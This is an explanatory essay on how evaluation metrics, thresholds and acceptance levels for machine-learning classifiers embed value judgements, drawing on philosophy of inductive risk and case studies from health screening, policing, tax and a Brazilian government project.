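# Choosing Evaluation Criteria for Machine-Learning Systems: Whose Priorities Count and How to Make Them Public

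## What evaluation criteria are and where priorities enter them

A machine-learning system learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. It may sort moles into harmless and malignant, or pick out tax returns that look fraudulent. Before anyone relies on such a system, someone usually tests it on cases with known answers and decides whether the results are good enough. Evaluation criteria are whatever the tester judges the system by: what they measure, the formula that turns test results into a number, and the level the number has to reach. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever picks a measure of performance also settles which errors matter most and who bears the risk. It disputes the view, found in many technical and legal discussions, that choosing criteria is pure engineering.

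In an invented screening programme, a system assesses 10,000 people, 500 of whom have a certain condition. Staff can run it at either of two settings. Setting A finds 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags 950 healthy people. Setting B finds 300 and wrongly flags 190. A classifies 90% of the 10,000 people correctly, and B classifies 96.1% correctly. Which setting is better?

B has the higher accuracy, but moving from A to B misses the condition in 150 more people while sparing 760 healthy people a false alarm. If the condition is an aggressive cancer and the follow-up is a quick blood test, most people would want A. If the condition is mild and the follow-up is surgery, most would want B. The counts are the same in both cases, but the harm of a missed case relative to a false alarm is different. Once someone has put a figure on that relative harm, they can use simple arithmetic to choose the setting.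 Koyejo's teaching slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, draw the same contrast between cancer diagnosis, where a missed case can mean death, and predicting whether offenders will reoffend, where a false alarm can keep someone imprisoned for too long.

### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Everyone in the programme falls into one of four groups: people correctly flagged, people correctly not flagged, people wrongly flagged (false positives) and people missed (false negatives). Statisticians call the table of these counts a confusion matrix.

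| | Has the condition (500) | Does not have it (9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives: A 450, B 300 | False positives: A 950, B 190 |
| Not flagged | False negatives: A 50, B 200 | True negatives: A 8,550, B 9,310 |

The column totals are the same for both settings, so the settings can differ only in how many of the 500 they find and how many of the 9,500 they wrongly flag. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) attributes the large number of competing measures to the many ways of reducing such a table to one number. Six rates are used most often.

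| Rate | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone assessed who have the condition | 5% | 5% |
| Recall | Share of people with the condition whom the system flags | 90% | 60% |
| False negative rate | Share of people with the condition whom it misses | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the condition whom it flags | 10% | 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have the condition | 32.1% | 61.2% |
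| Accuracy | Share of everyone about whom it is right | 90% | 96.1% |

Most confusion about these rates comes from losing track of the denominator. Setting A flags 10% of healthy people, which is its false positive rate, but about 68% of the people it flags are healthy, because the healthy outnumber the ill by nineteen to one. Some writers use "false positive rate" for the second figure (one minus precision), as Hand and colleagues note, so accurate reports on setting A could give its "false positive rate" as either 10% or 68%. The difference matters to people who set rules. *DACTYL* (2025), a study of software that detects AI-written text, notes that most educators want few students wrongly accused, and describes how to achieve this either by capping the false positive rate or by setting a minimum precision. The cap limits the share of honest students who are accused, while the minimum precision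 limits the share of accusations that are false.

Accuracy has a different weakness. A programme that flagged nobody would be correct for 95% of the 10,000 people, which beats setting A, but it would find none of the people it was meant to find. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sectors of five countries. One, at a regional police department, was modelling where cars would crash. Crashes are so rare that the model looked "100% accurate", which pleased senior managers, but its precision was only 20%. Accuracy is still the usual measure. Hand and colleagues cite a review of published comparisons in which about 97% of the results were error rates (one minus accuracy).

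### Metric, threshold and acceptance level

The system in the example gives each person a score, and staff flag everyone who scores above a cut-off, called the threshold. A and B are the same system with different thresholds. B's is higher, so A flags everyone B flags and 910 more people. A metric is a formula, such as recall or precision, that summarises the results. An acceptance level is the lowest value of a metric at which someone will treat the system as good enough for a stated use. A hospital that requires recall of at least 85% would accept A and reject B, while one that requires precision of at least 50% would accept B and reject A.

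People often confuse the three, and the terminology adds to the confusion. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, for instance, call the acceptance level an "acceptance threshold". But each can go wrong independently of the others. A team can leave the threshold at the usual 0.5 without thinking about it, although the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that this value suits only problems where the two classes are about equally common and the two errors about equally serious. In screening for a condition that one person in twenty has, the classes are not equally common and the errors are probably not equally serious. Capacity can also determine the threshold. A clinic with room for 500 follow-up appointments can use B, which flags 490 people, but not A, which flags 1,400. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) treats the number of cases an institution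 can act on as a political decision, since somebody chose to fund 500 appointments rather than 1,400.

Acceptance levels are the part most likely to be missing. One contractor whom Veale and colleagues interviewed had agreed with a police department on a target of around 75% accuracy before building a risk score for gang members. By contrast, *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) found that the team on a Brazilian government project that sorts citizens' proposals by theme had metrics but no shared level at which the results would count as acceptable. The European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no number. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk framework, also does not set how much risk is tolerable, on the ground that this depends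 on the use and the organisation.

### Where someone has to choose

The weights given to different errors and the acceptance level are the most visible choices. Others come earlier, and someone who sees only the final score may not realise that anyone made them.

| Choice | What someone must decide | Two people who would decide differently |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Which recorded event stands in for the thing that matters | A finance director wants to predict patients' costs; a ward doctor wants to predict their illness |
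| Test population | On whom to test the system | A national screening manager tests the general public; the head of a specialist clinic tests referred patients |
| Metric | Which formula summarises the four counts | A patients' charity asks for recall; a clinic with a long waiting list asks for precision |
| Cost of each error | How much worse one kind of mistake is than the other | Someone whose cancer went unnoticed would accept many false alarms to prevent one miss; someone who had needless surgery would accept few |
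| Groups compared | Whose results to report separately | A dermatologist compares skin tones; a rural health officer compares villages with cities |
| Comparator | What the system has to compete with | A hospital short of staff compares it with doing nothing; a patient with a good specialist compares it with that specialist |
| Acceptance level | What value of the metric will do | A vendor proposes 85% recall because current practice reaches it; a bereaved family wants 95% |

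The choice of which outcome to predict can matter more than every later choice. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues analysed an algorithm that large US health systems used to select patients for extra care (retold in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The algorithm predicted each patient's future care costs, and the health systems treated high predicted cost as high need. The predictions were accurate for every group. But the health system had historically spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Testing how well the algorithm predicted cost would not have revealed this disparity. Predicting illness instead would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A modeller in a justice ministry described a similar worry to Veale and colleagues.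 The ministry wanted to predict offending, but its data recorded convictions, and some racial groups may face a higher chance of conviction. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) summarises fieldwork by Passi and Barocas, who found that data science teams arrive at such targets through judgement and negotiation.

Changing the test population can reverse a ranking. Suppose a specialist clinic runs the screening system on referred patients, 30% of whom have the condition, and each setting's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Setting A is still 90% accurate, but setting B drops to 86.6%. Setting A becomes the more accurate one once the base rate passes about 21%, so a vendor could make either setting look better by choosing the test population. Precision changes even more. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions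 and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

There is some direct evidence that people prioritise different metrics. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed 837 US residents pairs of hypothetical models for matching applicants to jobs and asked them twenty times which was better. The two largest groups, of 377 and 368 people, had opposite priorities. One valued precision and gave little weight to specificity (one minus the false positive rate), and the other did the reverse. Both measures penalise false positives, so many people would not notice the distinction the groups disagreed about. Nearly 95% of the participants had experience of developing machine-learning models, however, and the split might look quite different among ordinary job seekers.

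The choice of which groups to compare also determines how much data testers need. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients and still misrepresent Black women, so poor results for them may go unnoticed. People also disagree about which quantity should be equal across the groups.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to name their comparator explicitly, whether it is people working without AI, an older tool or another AI system. "Human performance" is too vague, since it could mean the average dermatologist or the best one. The required performance also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists give high-risk patients a yearly skin check. They argue that a system that replaces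 those checks should outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level.

### Who gains and who loses

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses, oversees or is affected by a system. NIST's *Appendix A* lists many such roles, but five are enough for the screening programme.

B gives the developer a better headline figure for selling the system, 96.1% against 90%. The buyer, say a regional health authority, pays for 1,400 follow-up appointments under A and 490 under B. Under B, it may also pay later to treat the 150 people whom only A would have caught, though perhaps from another year's budget. For the operators, who act on the flags, two in three flags under A are false alarms, which is tiring and tends to erode trust in the system. Under B their work feels more worthwhile, and they rarely learn about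 the people the system missed. A regulator accountable for preventable deaths has reason to favour A, while one that polices unnecessary treatment has reason to favour B.

Affected people, those about whom the system produces its outputs, have different interests. For 9,090 of the 10,000, the choice of setting changes nothing. Another 150 have the condition and are found only under A. The remaining 760 are healthy and avoid a false alarm only under B. Nobody can tell beforehand which group they will fall into, so a person asked in advance would have to weigh the risk of a missed condition against the risk of a false alarm, but usually nobody asks them. NIST notes that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system, and that the organisation that develops a system may measure risk differently from the one that runs it. The developer's test report may therefore leave out the number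 the buyer needs, and the people screened may see neither the report nor that number.

### Value judgements and factual errors

Checking the table would settle some disagreements about A and B. Suppose a health official reads that B is 96.1% accurate and tells reporters that 96 of every 100 people it flags have the condition. This is a factual error, and anyone can use the table to check that the correct number is 61. Now suppose the official says that missing one case is as bad as raising ten false alarms. This is a value judgement, a claim about what matters and how much, so no further testing of the system could show it to be false. A colleague who would accept only three false alarms to avoid a missed case disagrees with the official, but has not made a factual error.

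Value judgements can still rest on factual errors. The official may believe that the follow-up is a painless scan, learn that it is a biopsy, and lower the figure from ten to four. It therefore helps to clear up the facts first, because doing so will shrink some apparent conflicts of values. Other conflicts will remain. Some people, for example, reject setting any rate of exchange. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that even assuming such a rate exists is a contested moral position, because it implies that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

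A single sentence often contains both kinds of claim. "B is better because it is more accurate" cites a true figure but also assumes that the two kinds of error are equally serious, an assumption Hand and colleagues think is wrong for most problems. The two kinds of claim are harder to separate in the case of the cost-predicting health algorithm. If its users meant to help the sickest patients, treating cost as a measure of need was a factual error, as the data on chronic illness showed. If they meant to reduce spending, cost was the right thing to predict, and the objection to it is moral. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* proposes that data scientists lay out the options and their consequences and that stakeholders choose among them. In the health case, someone would have had to notice before any modelling began that choosing what to predict also meant choosing whom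 to help.

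## Which judgements evaluators can hand over and which they cannot

If data scientists lay out the options and stakeholders choose among them, the people who build and test a system can confine themselves to facts. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about how far work can be divided this way. They mostly had scientists and policy makers in mind, but an evaluator of a machine-learning system is in a similar position. The evidence is incomplete, other people will act on the evaluator's report, and some people will be worse off if it is wrong.

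### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Nobody in that debate denied that values influence which problems scientists study. Defenders of value-free science replied that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, therefore looked for a value judgement within scientific method itself. His argument has four steps:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
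2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in their capacity as scientists.

Most people would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner pointed out that statisticians also choose how much evidence to require whenever they pick a significance level, which limits how often they will mistake chance for a real effect. The customary levels were 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and he quoted a textbook passage that said there was "nothing sacred" about them. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the danger he described, which is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting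 or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

With a machine-learning system, this risk arises at two levels. An operator who flags a patient accepts a hypothesis about that patient, and a hospital that approves the system accepts the hypothesis that it will do as well on future patients as it did in the test.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis "this batch is free of live virus" doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all is bound to serve somebody badly.

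For example, suppose tests make it 99.9% probable that the batch is clean. Jeffrey's rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, add the results, and choose the action with the higher total. A vet should use the batch if she thinks infecting a monkey is 100 times as bad as protecting it is good, because the odds that the batch is clean are 999 to 1. A physician who thinks the ratio for a child is 10,000 to 1 should refuse it. Both can use the same 99.9% probability. If everyone applied the physician's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine worth using.

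Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99.9%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. Later writers often cite Jeffrey as having shown that scientists can simply report their degrees of belief. But Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) that Jeffrey wrote only that he seemed to have been driven to this conclusion, and that it had "great difficulties".

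### Judgements that come before the probability

Jeffrey's proposal assumes that scientists can reach a probability without making value judgements. Douglas disputed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results, and policy makers who receive only the final figure never see those risks.

Her best example concerns slides of rat liver. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, which became central to how regulators set acceptable levels of the chemical. Pathologists have classified the slides from the female rats at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. Their tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 could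 not agree, even with a new classification system meant to make things clearer, so they decided by majority vote.

If a pathologist calls every borderline growth benign, dioxin looks safer and the public bears the risk of error, whereas calling them all malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its rules. Douglas supports precautions such as hiding from pathologists which rats received dioxin, so that their errors fall evenly on dosed and undosed animals. This could not fully work here because the slides showed liver damage at the two higher doses, which also produced most of the borderline cases.

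Douglas allows values only a limited role. Concern for public health may affect how much evidence a pathologist requires before calling a growth benign, but wanting dioxin to be dangerous is no evidence that it is. She also accepts that her argument does not apply to some research, either because an error is extremely unlikely or because it would harm nobody outside the field, as with research on the coherence of atom beams. Few systems that screen patients or defendants meet either condition. The people who label these systems' training data make much the same judgements as the pathologists did, and usually nobody records how they handled the borderline cases.

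### Error costs in training

In 2021 the philosopher Koray Karaca applied the argument to binary classifiers, which sort cases into two classes. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk, 2021) explains it plainly. A finite set of training cases is compatible with many different models, which philosophers call underdetermination, so the modeller's choices help determine which model results. One of these choices is the loss function, a formula for how bad each mistake in training is. Training adjusts the model to make the total loss as small as possible. In cost-insensitive training every mistake counts the same, while in cost-sensitive training the modeller gives some mistakes more weight.

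Suppose the training data include 100 people who look identical on everything the system measures, 20 of whom have the condition. The model has to treat them all alike. Flagging them all produces 80 false positives, and flagging none produces 20 false negatives. If every mistake counts the same, training will produce a model that flags none. If the modeller counts a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total penalty is 200 for flagging none and 80 for flagging all, so training on the same data will produce a model that flags all 100.

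According to Sterkenburg, Karaca saw value judgements mainly in cost-sensitive training and treated cost-insensitive training as aiming only at accuracy. Sterkenburg objects in a footnote that the evidence doesn't force a modeller to count all mistakes equally either. In the example, equal weights leave 20 ill people without follow-up to spare 80 healthy people a false alarm. A modeller who keeps the software's default setting makes that trade, perhaps without noticing.

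Karaca also argued that inductive risk arises again when someone decides whether to accept the finished model. That person often works for a different organisation and may weigh the errors differently. A hospital that considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm may find that every system on the market comes from developers who counted the two as equal. It can reject them all or accept the least bad, but it cannot get a model built to its own weighting.

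### What a calibrated score leaves to the user

A modeller can avoid much of this by training the system to output probabilities instead of verdicts. For the 100 people above, a calibrated system would output 0.2, however bad anyone thinks it is to miss a case. A clinic that follows up with a blood test could then flag everyone above 0.05, while one that follows up with surgery could flag only those above 0.5. A theorem gives the best threshold for any relative weighting of the two kinds of error. The two clinics are like Jeffrey's vet and physician, and his reply works for them. Karaca's claim that modellers have to weigh the errors during training therefore holds only for systems that will output only verdicts.

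But they do have to leave them out. If a modeller weights missed cases tenfold and presents the system's outputs as probabilities, the score for those 100 people will be about 0.71 (200 divided by 280). A clinic that treats that score as the actual risk will overestimate it more than threefold. If the clinic then adjusts its own threshold because missed cases are serious, it will count the same concern twice.

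Even when a system gives calibrated probabilities, its developer still has to make several judgements, including how to label the cases. Suppose that of 100 similar slides, 10 are plainly malignant and 10 are borderline. A laboratory that labels borderline growths benign will get a score of 0.1 for such slides, and one that labels them malignant will get 0.2. Each score is calibrated against its own laboratory's labels, so no calibration test that uses those labels can reveal the difference. Yet a doctor who treats anyone scoring above 0.15 would treat these patients only if the scores came from the second laboratory. Similarly, the justice ministry that had only conviction data could get a calibrated probability of conviction, even if everyone who used it called it a risk of offending.

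The developer also chooses the data. Sterkenburg's main example is an early system for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 using zip codes from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office. They reported that it failed on some writing styles absent from the training set. Calibration likewise holds only for people like those in the data, and only while the world stays much the same. A score calibrated for the general public will usually be wrong for patients already referred to a specialist. Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, argues that assuming the future will resemble the past has ethical importance of its own, because it erodes human agency. Predictions of reoffending raise this worry because they use other people's records to forecast what one person will do.

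The loss function remains a choice even when the modeller wants only accurate probabilities, because no model fits every kind of case and the loss function affects where the remaining errors fall. Two common options, logarithmic loss and squared error, treat false reassurance differently. If a system lowers its estimated probability of illness from 0.01 to 0.001 for someone who turns out to be ill, the penalty rises by half under logarithmic loss, from 4.6 to 6.9, but only from 0.98 to just under 1 under squared error. Someone who particularly fears telling ill people that they are almost certainly well therefore has a reason to prefer logarithmic loss. Developers may have quite different reasons for their choice. LeCun's team used squared error, and they could not simply count mistakes because their training method required a formula with well-behaved derivatives.

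Finally, someone has to decide which groups to check the score for. Imagine 1,000 people with a score of 0.3, half of them men and half women. If 100 of the men and 200 of the women have the condition, the score is calibrated for the 1,000 as a whole, but the real risk is 20% for the men and 40% for the women. A clinic that flags people with scores above 0.35 will miss all 200 women who are ill, even though the women's real risk is above that threshold. It can discover this only if somebody breaks the results down by sex. Calibration within each group is not enough either. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) uses data on COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, to examine how an instrument free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact. Whether it does depends on how and where people use it, which is partly outside the developer's control.

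### Is calibration itself something to accept?

Rudner's answer to Jeffrey applies here too, because "This score is calibrated" is a hypothesis that an evaluator tests on a limited number of cases. If the test includes 100 people with a score of 0.3, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated system anywhere from 21 to 39 positives. With ten people from a small minority at the same score, one to six positives would be unsurprising. Someone has to decide how closely the observed rate must match the score, and how many members of the minority to recruit.

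Jeffrey could reply that the evaluator should report this uncertainty as well. That does not end the regress, but the remaining uncertainty usually matters less. Whether 0.3 really means 0.25 is important to a user with a threshold of 0.28, who can ask for more data, but not to a user who acts on any score above 0.05. For the small minority, the uncertainty is too wide for this to help much, and whoever set the test's budget has in effect decided how reliable the score will be for them.

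Evaluators also face a practical obstacle to reporting everything. Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results. Users of machine-learning systems often want something simpler than a probability. If a court wants risk rated "low", "medium" or "high", the developer must decide where "high" begins, and a judge who sees only the word cannot tell whether it stands for 0.3 or 0.7.

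### How far the argument extends

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that designing a system involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do, and that in the penal system these can weigh more heavily on some people than on others. Sterkenburg lists the six stages at which Biddle finds such choices: framing the problem, choosing data, balancing accuracy against explainability, picking a conception of fairness, choosing the form of the output, and deciding how open to be once the system is in use. Biddle discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a case about proprietary reoffending scores in sentencing. A judge who receives such a score does so after the developer has made choices at most of these stages, and because the algorithm is proprietary, the judge may have no way to find out what they were.

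Some philosophers go further and hold that values enter the inductive step itself, where the algorithm generalises from data to a model. Gabbrielle Johnson makes one such argument. As Sterkenburg reconstructs it, data never determine a single model, so designers must add principles, such as a preference for simplicity. On this argument, the algorithm is value-laden because nobody can justify these principles without eventually appealing to social or political considerations.

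Sterkenburg thinks this argument is too quick, because what designers add may be a belief about the subject matter. LeCun's team, for example, built into their network the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. This is a claim about images, and it can be right or wrong. Nobody can give such assumptions an ultimate justification, as Hume argued about all reasoning from past to future. But social values could not supply one either, so the lack of one does not show that social values are needed. Sterkenburg makes a similar reply to Ravit Dotan, who starts from a mathematical result that no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem.

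He does not claim that any stage of machine learning is value-free. He accepts that designers choose loss functions and starting values partly for convenience, and he doubts that anyone can neatly separate the design of an algorithm from the social purpose it serves. He also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, which he notes philosophers generally regard as the strongest of this kind, so his objection does not affect Rudner's and Douglas's arguments. It is still useful to an evaluator, who could otherwise spend months documenting hundreds of technical decisions as though each were a moral one. A better guide is whether a different decision would move errors from one set of people to another. Changing the labelling rules or error weights plainly does this. Changing the starting values for training may occasionally do it too, and the developer can check by training the model several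 times with different values and comparing who gets which result.

Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value-freedom as an ideal for a scientific community controlling its errors over the long run. They hold that it manages inductive risk better than bringing values in. This is plausible for research findings that other laboratories will check. It is harder to apply to a deployed classifier, because a patient whose cancer the classifier misses this year gains nothing from a correction published in five years.

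### A practical division

Evaluators can hand a judgement over to users if users can still change it after they receive the system. If users can't change it but can take it into account, evaluators can only disclose it. A few judgements need authority from someone outside the development team, because they bind people who never agreed to let the team decide for them.

| Judgement | What the evaluator can do with it | What others need for it |
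|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Pass it on | Calibrated scores, with counts of both kinds of error at many thresholds |
| Acceptance level | Pass it on | Results with margins of error, and no built-in "pass" mark |
| Labelling of borderline cases | Disclose it | The written rule, and how often labellers disagreed |
| Training population | Disclose it | Where, when and from whom the data came |
| Groups checked for calibration | Disclose it | Results and numbers of cases for each group, and a list of groups nobody checked |
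| Outcome predicted in a public service | Seek outside authority | The alternatives, and whom the service would select under each |
| Error costs in a system that outputs only verdicts | Seek outside authority before training | Trial versions at several error-cost ratios, with the resulting errors |

The last row does not belong under disclosure, even though a developer can easily publish the weights. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, argues that revealing values after the fact suits choices about how to formulate the problem, but not inductive risk. A reader who learns that a "risk of offending" score really predicts convictions can interpret it more cautiously. But if a hospital learns that its supplier treated one missed case as equal to three false alarms, it still cannot convert the model's verdicts into the ones a ratio of ten would have produced.

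Users are also not entitled to make a judgement just because evaluators pass it on to them. A clinic that raises its threshold to save on appointments is choosing for patients who will probably never hear of the decision. Silk adds that people harmed by an algorithm often have to prove it wrong, while the companies that run it hold most of the evidence and may hide the results. Arguments about public accountability start from cases like these. In sentencing, a developer can give a judge a well-calibrated probability and leave the judge to decide how to use it, but whether a prediction of future crime should lengthen a sentence is a question for the legislature and the higher courts.

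## Deciding what counts as success before testing begins

Four decisions should come before testing: which outcome to predict, on whom and in what conditions to test the system, what to compare it with, and how good it has to be. A user can still choose a threshold after receiving the system.

Ferreira and colleagues studied how one team made these decisions between January 2025 and March 2026. The team was building the Brazilian classifier described earlier, which was meant to help ministries analyse and answer citizens' proposals. The researchers collected all 43 of the project's surviving scripts, notes and other records, and interviewed six people, one of them from the government side. From the records they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The team had written down only 38 of these, and none of the 17 that described what would make the project worthwhile. Ferreira worked on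 the team as an engineer, so the researchers had excellent access, but interviewees were talking to a colleague. A study of one project also can't show how common such omissions are.

### The outcome and its labels

The outcome people care about is often missing from the data, so a team needs a substitute. It can use events that an organisation already records, which are cheap and plentiful. It can ask experts to judge each case, which usually gets closer to the real aim but costs more, and experts disagree. Or it can investigate a random sample of cases, which is slow and takes up staff time. Modellers have reason to prefer existing records because they can start at once, while managers often want categories that match their own reports.

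In Brazil the outcome was "the theme of a proposal", but nobody had decided what the themes were. The government body, the team and its moderators passed around a list of categories, and then somebody rejected it as not at all what they wanted. The team then adopted a taxonomy that the federal administration already used. Managers knew its terms, and it gave the team reference labels for calculating metrics. The government director who had overseen the request considered it only the best taxonomy available, and complained that it used the administration's language rather than the citizens'. The researchers found no sign that anyone had checked the categories with the people who wrote the proposals.

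Metrics can improve even when the categories are poorly chosen. The team later reorganised its classes and its metrics went up, but nobody confirmed that the results had become more useful. If a model keeps confusing "housing" with "urban planning", for example, merging the two classes removes those errors, but the model has learned nothing new and an official who deals only with housing is worse off.

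Records of past investigations have a different problem, because they show where investigators looked. In late 2016, a police modeller told Veale and colleagues about a model of human trafficking. The force had very few reports, and after a tip-off led officers to investigate car washes, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes. It would have scored well on the force's own records, because the test cases came from the same investigations as the training cases. Officers would have discovered the mistake only if they had investigated somewhere else. Disputes over labels also arose in Amsterdam's attempt to predict welfare fraud, discussed below.

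### The people and conditions tested

Sellers usually have results from wherever they already operate, and want buyers to accept them. Buyers have more reason to want a local trial, although they may not want to pay for one or wait for it. Driverless cars are a current example. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety rules for Great Britain, cites research by the US operator Waymo, which found that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee accepts that operators have such studies but is not convinced that results from US cities will carry over to London's complex road network.

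A buyer without its own specialists may not notice that a model suits its situation poorly. One tax official told Veale and colleagues that a large supplier was selling a poorer European country models trained in other countries. The official expected the models to fit badly and thought the buyer was not ready to pay for staff who could understand or adapt them.

Conditions can also change because people act on the predictions. The police lead on a crime-forecasting project said that crime moved elsewhere once officers began patrolling where the model predicted it, and that the model's chance of being right "just tanked" in the first four weeks. The team began retraining the model every two or three weeks and adding data on where officers had been, and by the third update it was improving. Tests on old records could not have revealed the drop, since no officer had acted on the model's forecasts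 when those crimes took place. A team that expects such a reaction needs a live trial, preferably a small one.

### The comparator

Two police projects in the same interviews show that a system's success depends on what it is compared with. A contractor said that one department mainly wanted to know whether it would learn anything new from the model. In another force, staff were disappointed that computer-generated crime maps looked like the ones analysts had been drawing. The modeller thought they had missed the point, because the maps were automatic and saved several days of work. The system added almost nothing to what the analysts already knew, but it was a success when judged by the time it saved them.

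People who already do a job tend to compare a system with their own skill, while whoever pays for the job tends to compare costs. If they don't agree on a comparison before the test, they may find months later that the system passed but nobody uses it. A vendor has a reason to propose the weakest baseline the buyer will accept, such as doing nothing. If the buyer accepts it, the system may replace something better.

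A team sometimes finds its standard of comparison by accident. One of Ferreira and colleagues' interviewees described a prototype that used commercial AI models to organise proposals for Brazil's Climate Plan. The ministry agreed with the themes the prototype produced, so the team decided that its own models had to do at least as well. Commercial models therefore set the target, although the government's guideline was to avoid tying the platform to a ready-made commercial product.

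Choosing a comparator also means arranging to measure it. The Brazilian team planned to compare the predictions of a related system, which flags unacceptable content, with the decisions of human moderators, but never received the moderators' feedback.

### The acceptance level

A team can set a numerical threshold, require the system to outperform a baseline, ask experts to judge a sample of its outputs, or leave the decision to someone in authority. A threshold helps engineers and contractors because they know when they have finished. Senior officials may prefer to keep their discretion, particularly if they will take the blame for a failure.

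In Brazil, the person responsible for product and subject matter expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that the team had never defined one. An engineer said that stakeholders could not tell what a result meant from its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Acceptance depended on three separate judgements. The technical team checked whether the results were coherent and matched human classifications, managers considered whether the categories made sense, and the third judgement, a political one, was whether the system was mature enough to launch without damaging the platform's credibility. These judgements could conflict, and no one had decided which would prevail. Subject experts who looked at a sample called it "still very far off" without saying how close would be enough. At another point, the electoral calendar blocked the launch of a solution that the team considered ready,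 although they had never measured readiness. Without a defined acceptance level, a system cannot pass or fail, and whether it is accepted depends on who is in charge at the time.

By contrast, the 75% accuracy target for the gang-member risk score left the contractor room to make the score easier to understand. He cut the variables from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then eight, so that people could see how it worked. Veale and colleagues report that the commissioners preferred to trade any accuracy above the target for interpretability. Two tax agencies made similar choices without mentioning a target. Their staff could build neural networks but often used simpler models because internal customers wanted to understand the logic.

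Whether accuracy above the target is surplus depends on whom you ask. If a model that scores 10,000 people drops from 80% accuracy to 75%, it gets 500 more people wrong. A police manager may consider that a fair trade for a score that officers can explain, and someone wrongly rated as dangerous might agree if the explanation makes the rating easier to challenge.

### When staff can act on only 200 cases

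Suppose a tax office receives 20,000 returns, 400 of which contain serious errors, and has enough staff to investigate 200. It is choosing between two models that rank returns by risk.

| Returns investigated | Errors found with model X | Errors found with model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 120 | 90 |
| Top 2,000 | 280 | 340 |

With 200 investigations, X is better, because 60% of them find an error compared with 45% for Y. How the models rank the other 19,800 returns does not affect the result. If the office could investigate 2,000, Y would be better. A metric that averages performance over the whole list might therefore favour the wrong model. With only 200 investigations, even a perfect ranking would find only 200 of the 400 errors, so no model could meet an acceptance level of 60% recall.

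The limit of 200 investigations is a budget decision, like the clinic's 500 appointments, and it leaves at least half of the errors uninvestigated. Testers can show the effect of this limit by reporting how many more errors each model would find with 300 or 400 investigations. Otherwise a finance director may blame the model for errors that were missed because there were too few staff to investigate them.

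How staff use the list also matters. One police force that ranked vulnerable victims asked its ethics committee for advice, and the committee told it to work down the list in order but let professional judgement override the system. If help may run out before the end of the list, the order matters a great deal. In another project, officers saw the top three predicted locations and chose between them. In that case, it is more important that at least one of the three is good and that officers can tell which.

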